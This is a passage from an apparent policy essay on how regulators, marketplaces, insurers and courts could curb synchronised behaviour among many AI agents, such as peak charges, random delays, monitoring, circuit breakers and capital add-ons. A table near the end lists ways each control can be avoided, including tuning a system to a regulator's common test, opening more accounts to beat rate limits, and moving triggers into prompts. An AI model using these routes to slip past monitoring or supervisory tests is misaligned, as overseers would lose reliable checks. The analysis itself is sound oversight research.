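Texas is now changing the charge, partly because it no longer targets the right hours. ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026) says that the charge brings large reductions at summer peaks but not at net-load peaks, when demand minus wind and solar output is highest and the system is under most stress. Mondaq's *Request For Comments On Texas PUCT Draft Report Regarding Transmission Cost Recovery* (2026) summarises a related finding by staff of the state's utility commission that some large customers reduce their bills without a matching reduction in the costs they cause. Because the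 charge divides a fixed total, other customers pay what these users avoid.

The staff's draft recommendations include counting more peaks and measuring each one over a longer interval. If the annual charge stayed the same, a megawatt drawn at one peak would cost about $5,600 with twelve peaks, compared with $16,750 with four, so correctly predicting a peak would save a third as much. A longer interval would make each cut in demand more disruptive. A 2025 state law requires the commission to amend its rules by the end of 2026. Ring's *Latest Texas PUC Staff Transmission Cost Recovery Rules Would Make Explicit* reports that staff were still modifying the twelve-peak proposal.

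### Prices for busy hours

Some AI providers have charged less at quiet times. In February 2025 DeepSeek cut its prices by 50% to 75% between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, and it ended the discount that September. Like cheap night electricity, a discount with a fixed start can create a new peak, because thousands of scheduled agents may all start at 16:30. Several large providers avoid this by halving the price of "batch" requests, which customers allow them to answer at any time within a day. The provider can then run these requests in its quiet hours without announcing when those are.

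These prices protect the provider's servers but not the shops and booking sites that the agents use. A website could bill each account at the end of the month for the requests it sent during the site's busiest seconds. Suppose 10,000 agents respond to an alert in the same second. A deployer that gives its agent a random delay of up to 300 seconds has only about a 1 in 300 chance of sending its request in that second. The charge would give deployers a financial reason to add the delay that British law had to impose on car chargers.

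This works only if agents cannot predict which seconds will count. Otherwise they would all avoid the same seconds, as electricity users in Texas avoid the same hours. The website could choose the seconds at random from the month's busy periods, with busier seconds more likely to be chosen.

The website already has the data it needs, the time of each request and the account that sent it, and it could collect the money with its other fees. But the sums may be too small to change behaviour. If the servers needed only for the peak cost $8,000 a month, each of the 10,000 agents would owe 80 cents. A firm with 5,000 agents would notice a bill of $4,000, but a household would not rewrite its agent's code to save 80 cents. Billing the company that built the household's agent would be more effective, because that company can change every copy of the agent.

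A peak charge also does nothing about agents that choose the same supplier at different times. The supplier can deal with that by raising its price as its stock runs out, provided the agents check the current price before ordering.

### Capital, liability and insurance

Financial regulators could use capital requirements to make correlated trading more expensive. Banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses, and the largest international banks must hold more because their failure would harm others. A similar add-on could depend on how closely a firm's AI-driven trades follow those of other firms. Suppose there are 20 equally large firms with equally volatile trades. A firm whose average correlation with the other 19 is 0.5 contributes 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 times its own variance to the variance of the total, compared with 4.8 times at a correlation of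 0.2. An add-on proportional to this contribution would be less than half as large for the firm with the lower correlation, even though its own trades are just as risky.

The supervisor would need each firm's trades, or its systems' answers to a common test, and would face the same baseline problems in measuring correlation. It wouldn't collect any money, because the firm bears the cost by holding more capital. The tool covers only businesses that already have capital requirements, which excludes nearly everyone who deploys a shopping or travel agent.

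Meng and Chen estimate that correlated AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger, which they call economically significant relative to the countercyclical buffer, a capital requirement of 0% to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets that regulators vary with the credit cycle. Their estimate is a proportion of the loss, not of risk-weighted assets, so the comparison cannot show how large an add-on should be. In their model, human judgement deteriorates while firms rely on AI, so the pressure to adopt AI has to fall further to reverse a monoculture than it had to rise to create one. By that reasoning, there is a case for acting early, because a late charge would have to be higher than one that prevents the monoculture.

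Courts could divide liability among providers by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed this for a drug whose victims could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills their mothers took. When 10,000 agents crash a booking site, there may similarly be no single agent that caused the crash. If the site loses $100,000 and one provider's models run 60% of the agents, that provider would pay $60,000.

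The site would have to prove each provider's share, and a court would award the money. Market share is only a rough measure of responsibility. With the earlier illustrative correlations of 0.5 within a model family and 0.2 between families, providers with 60%, 30% and 10% of the agents contribute about 67%, 26% and 7% of the variance. A more serious flaw is that a provider whose agents wait random times would pay as much as a rival of the same size whose agents all arrive at once. Dividing the loss in proportion to the requests each provider sent during the crash would reward providers for spreading their agents out. The site would also have to persuade the court that sending one ordinary request can be wrongful.

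Insurers also have a reason to charge for correlation. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $1 million, and will seldom receive more than 20. If all the deployers use one model that fails everywhere once a century, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer pays $100 million in the bad year. It has to hold money for that year or buy cover from another insurer, so it should charge less to a customer whose model differs from the rest.

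An insurer could collect the charge as part of the premium without any new law. It would need to know which model and version each customer runs, which it can ask for in the application. But an insurer considers only the claims it has to pay, so the premium would not reflect harm to uninsured websites or to customers of other insurers. It can also exclude failures that hit many customers at once, much as many cyber policies exclude war. The deployers would then bear the loss themselves, and their premiums would give them no reason to choose a different model.

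### Whether providers and insurers already bear enough

Opponents of new charges can argue that the companies best able to prevent correlated failures already lose money when those failures happen. A provider whose agents crash its customers' favourite booking site will get complaints, bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. Insurers will raise premiums without a regulator's instruction. The victims can also protect themselves, since a website can limit requests and an exchange can halt trading. Charges would add paperwork, and a badly designed one could synchronise previously independent agents. Regulators also have little reason to hurry, because most of the losses measured in the hiring models are small.

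This argument is strongest when the party harmed also controls access. A shop that loses orders when its site crashes has the motive and the means to charge agents or make them queue, so a regulator could add little.

A provider's incentive to make its agents less alike is weaker where the harm is spread across a market. In the example of 1,000 deployers, the provider of the common model would lose no customers, because each would still be 10 better off with the model than without it. The loss would affect both customers and non-customers, so a provider that made its agents less alike would bear the cost and share the benefit with its rivals. Reputation helps only if people notice the harm and trace it to the model. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the loss from a shared algorithm may be hard to notice, because it can persist at a low level without a shock that draws attention to it.

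## Who could enforce these remedies: the 2026 proposals

A peak charge needs someone with the right to collect it, and every other remedy needs someone with the power to impose it. Three works from 2026 help show who that could be. The most detailed, a study Reid and colleagues wrote for the Australian government in August, sorts deployments by how much authority the interacting agents have in common.

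### Three settings

- **Singular governance.** One organisation runs every agent, as in a company's IT help desk where one agent sorts requests and others reset passwords. The company can change any of them, so it can apply any control itself.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations run agents under shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a marketplace. Each controls only its own agents, and whoever runs the shared system controls what passes between them.
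- **Open environments.** Agents meet on the public internet, where no authority covers them all. Some may follow voluntary standards, but most of the shared services that such standards need, such as identity registers, are still immature.

Once customers send their own agents, a company with a service agent on its website governs only one side of each conversation, though it may still believe that it governs the whole system.

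### Who controls synchronised agents

The failure closest to lost load diversity, which Reid and colleagues call "destabilising dynamics", appears under federated governance. Many agents respond to the same signal with the same action, without contacting one another, and together they disturb the market or system they share. The disturbance then becomes a new signal for all of them, as when shoppers' agents keep switching to the cheapest energy retailer in a small market. The market or system can then swing back and forth or crash. Bank runs and flash crashes already work this way, but Reid and colleagues expect agents to bring comparable speed and scale to markets outside high-frequency trading.

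The evidence for this is thin. The energy example is hypothetical, and the real case is the Flash Crash of 2010, which involved trading programs but no language models. In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected several agents on purpose.

For most failures between organisations, the study lists something that each deployer can do. For destabilising dynamics it lists nothing at that level. Both of its controls belong to whoever runs the shared system:

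- **Mandatory transaction delays** give sellers, regulators and other agents time to respond before an agent's decision takes effect.
- **Population-scale monitoring** tracks how agents switch between marketplaces and how far their actions move together, and triggers tiered circuit breakers that slow or pause them.

The delay is meant to lengthen reaction time, while the one in British car chargers is meant to spread out demand. A longer reaction time doesn't require randomness, but if every agent waits exactly an hour, the whole surge arrives an hour later. Reid and colleagues specify neither the length of the delay nor its distribution. An operator that also wants to spread out the orders would have to make part of the wait random.

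Monitoring requires data that no single marketplace has, because an agent that moves from one site to another appears in two sets of records. Shared rules can help. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring participants to report incidents to one another and to hand over monitoring data as a safeguard against price collusion. The rules could also require each deployer to disclose which model its agents run on, since otherwise nobody in a shared market can tell how many agents run on the same one. A single marketplace could therefore start the register that a retrofit would need by making disclosure a condition of trading, without a law.

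Two more controls in the study would affect load diversity, although Reid and colleagues propose them for other failures. One is model diversification, which they recommend mainly where agents check one another's work and might all miss the same error. An organisation should find out which of its agents share a base model, training data or prompt style, and consider varying them. This is feasible when one organisation owns all the agents, but harder when deployers cannot see one another's models.

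The other control is a hard limit on each agent's rate of actions, use of resources and tool calls. A deployer can set such limits on its own agents even in an open environment, and they contain a single agent that runs out of control. Like account quotas, they don't prevent many agents from surging at once. An owner could also get around a website's limit by registering more agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers identified only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 each.

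Reid and colleagues identify the gaps but make no policy recommendations, leaving lawmakers to decide whether to fill them. According to the department's notice, the publication does not commit the government to anything. But they warn that identity systems, monitoring and breakers that work across platforms are cheaper to build while agent populations are small, and may be impossible to add later. Germany's experience with its inverters supports the point about cost.

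### A legal and a mathematical case for acting earlier

Reed and colleagues, a team of lawyers at Queen Mary University of London, treat correlated agents as a new systemic risk, one that endangers a whole sector. Firms whose agents learned from overlapping data may converge on one strategy without any contact between them, so rules against collusion would not apply. Outside finance, agents that decide when to share personal data, or which posts a platform should remove, could likewise all make the same mistake. Reed and colleagues contrast this with correlated behaviour among people, which they describe as always intentional. Bank runs are a counterexample, so agents probably just make correlated behaviour faster and stronger.

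The 2026 proposals would extend regulation to AI suppliers and supervise systems while they run. Contracts offer one way to reach suppliers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already requires firms that outsource IT to make sure the supplier reports important developments and gives the regulator access to its data. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. A similar rule could oblige a model provider to tell banks about an update before it takes effect, which would let supervisors stagger the banks' switch to the new version.

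For live supervision, Reed and colleagues point to the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the FCA on AI in retail finance. The review recommends that the FCA build an AI-based supervisory system, partly because a change in a shared model can affect many firms before any one of them notices a pattern.

Such a system would depend on information that firms have reason not to collect. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors its AI closely gathers evidence against itself, while a firm that barely monitors it can plead ignorance. For example, a bank that discovered its agents trade almost exactly like a competitor's would have such evidence. A supervisor would therefore have to run the comparison itself or promise not to punish firms for what they report.

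They also suggest judging an AI system by whether it performs at least as well as a person would. That standard would not detect the harm caused by many agents making the same choice at once. In the earlier example of ten suppliers, each of the 1,000 agents could choose as sensibly as a careful human buyer, and 900 orders would still fail.

The paper is a legal analysis with no data of its own on how agents behave, and it relies on a parliamentary committee's report for its discussion of herding. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposals would increase regulation of companies like Microsoft.

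Nagaraj and Lee (2026) make the case mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work for the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names, and they call the paper preliminary. They measure expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. If the agents in a fleet share a model, expected shortfall per agent never falls below a floor, however large the fleet, for the same reason that the variance of correlated agents doesn't.

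They conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor, and that somebody must limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. Institutions will not do enough of this voluntarily. In their model of cyberattacks that spread between institutions, each institution invests too little in prevention, and the shortfall is larger for institutions whose failure would spread further.

Part of this conclusion follows from Nagaraj and Lee's assumption that review cannot intercept actions that cause irreversible harm. Under that assumption, they prove that no amount of detection helps. The assumption is realistic for some actions, but for others a rule can give reviewers time to intervene. If every large payment by an agent has to wait ten minutes, a reviewer can cancel it, and detection becomes useful again. Limits on shared models therefore matter most for actions that reviewers cannot stop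 in time.

Their model also shows that such limits fail when agents defer to one another more under stress, because the agents then move together even if no two of them share an AI model. Mixing vendors doesn't help in that case, but varying what agents can see of one another might, for instance by showing them different summaries of recent trades.

The numbers in the paper are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say that estimating real ones is the central unsolved problem. The mathematics shows that a common exposure leaves a floor, but not whether the floor is high enough to justify a limit. The correlation ceiling that Meng and Chen suggest has a similar weakness, since its effect depends on uncertain estimates.

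### What financial supervisors have said and required

Supervisors have voiced the same concern, but most of their binding rules address a different one, the failure of an important supplier.

The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make markets more correlated. In October 2025 it examined how authorities monitor AI in finance and found that most had only begun to do so and lacked good data. Its reports are not binding. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned more specifically that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk, and that AI trading systems could take similar positions and sell together under stress. It responded with closer monitoring but did not limit the use of common models.

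Reed and colleagues report that the House of Commons Treasury Committee has recommended stress tests designed for AI by the end of 2026. The committee can't require these tests, but they suit the problem well because a supervisor could give every bank's trading agents the same false report in a simulation and count how many try to sell.

Britain's rules on critical third parties bind suppliers. The Treasury may designate a supplier if a "failure in, or disruption to" its services could threaten the financial system. A designated supplier must assess itself every year, test its response to disruption scenarios and take part in incident exercises. Regulators also review it every year. Reed and colleagues expect the few major model providers to become candidates for designation as financial firms come to depend on them. Other governments may object to British supervision of their companies.

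These duties concern resilience. If a model gives 40 banks the same bad advice without failing or being disrupted, designation would not oblige its provider to do anything about the similarity.

The EU's equivalent, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. Before signing a contract with a technology supplier, financial firms must consider how dependent on it they would become. European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 of them, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. DORA pushes firms towards an alternative supplier, which helps in an outage. But a bank can reduce its dependence by splitting its work between two providers and still get identical reactions to the same news from both providers' models.

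### Whether any binding rule covers correlation

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models come closest to a basis for enforcing these remedies. Every provider must document its model, and providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act defines systemic risk broadly enough that a regulator could argue it includes thousands of agents on one model reacting together.

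Nothing so far suggests that regulators read it that way. The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, requires them to assess four risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A provider that added synchronised behaviour to its assessment could examine only its own model, and no one would be responsible for assessing how closely that model resembles a competitor's.

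The Act's rules for high-risk systems leave the same gap. Once they apply, an organisation that uses such a system will have to monitor it and suspend its use if there is reason to suspect a risk. But a bank that sees only its own credit decisions has no reason to suspect that ten other banks reject the same people.

Competition law has moved further on one kind of correlation, shared pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, restricts pricing algorithms that several companies use and that draw on competitors' data. It applies when the companies have an agreement or when someone coerces them into following a recommended price, so it does not cover agents that independently reach the same price.

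Financial trading is the main exception. EU law requires trading venues to be able to slow down orders and to halt trading after a sharp price move, and American price bands have a similar effect. These rules work because they respond to the combined result of all the trading, so nobody has to prove that the traders' software is alike. Beyond trading venues, no binding rule in Britain or the EU appears to require anyone to measure or limit how similarly agents from different deployers behave.

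### Routes of enforcement

| Remedy | Who could impose it | How to check compliance | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random delay | Product regulator, for agents that companies sell; marketplace, for its own orders | Trigger many copies together and inspect the delay code | Build an agent privately or buy elsewhere |
| Spread-out or gradual triggers | Marketplace or financial regulator, by obliging deployers | Read the thresholds in the code | Move the trigger into the prompt |
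| Private random draw | Deployer, for its own agents; marketplace, by assigning numbers or options | Compare logged numbers with choices | Ignore the number or draw again |
| Rate and ramp limits | Provider, for model calls; website, for requests | The server enforces them | Open more accounts |
| Staggered signal | Platform that sends the signal | Compare what different accounts received | Pool the messages |
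| Cap on vendor share | Financial regulator or marketplace, for its members; nobody on the open internet | Match declared models with providers' records | Use a rebranded copy of the dominant model |
| Limit on correlation | Financial regulator | Give all firms the same test | Tune the system to the test |
| Halt | Exchange, payment network or provider, each in its own system; nobody across the open internet | The operator enforces it | Move to another venue |
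| Peak charge | Website or other shared service | Use request records | Split accounts or predict the charged period |

The most dependable remedies are those that a service's operator enforces on its own machines. Exchanges, websites and payment networks don't need a deployer's cooperation, and they can act without knowing which model sent an order. But they can treat agents differently from people only if they can tell them apart. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase, and Visa and Stripe have introduced similar systems. A network could delay those payments without delaying people's purchases, but an agent that types in its owner's ordinary card number looks like a person.

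The largest gap is in preparing a halt across many platforms. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought the operators together to do this, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt interrupted other companies' business.

### Agents on downloaded weights

Remedies that depend on a provider don't work for agents that run from downloaded weights. If the owner also built the agent, there is no seller for a product regulator to inspect. Rules for critical suppliers don't help either, because the owner isn't buying a service.

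Identity systems have the same weakness. Reid and colleagues write that commercial platforms can issue credentials to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, and that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. They contrast this with HTTPS, the secure web protocol, which uses certificates to prove a website's identity. Let's Encrypt, which issues these certificates free and automatically, became near-universal. No similar service exists for agents, and nobody has both the standing and the money to create one.

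Exchanges, websites and payment networks can still stop a self-hosted agent when it uses their systems. No enforcement route reaches self-hosted agents that act where nobody runs a common system. Suppose 10,000 households run such agents, and a false report of a shortage prompts each agent to email the nearest pharmacy and reserve a common medicine. With 2,000 pharmacies, each receives about five emails, too few to look like a surge, and payment networks have nothing to detect until people come to collect. The region's stock may be gone by then. Only the pharmacies and their wholesalers could limit the damage, by rationing what they sell to each customer.
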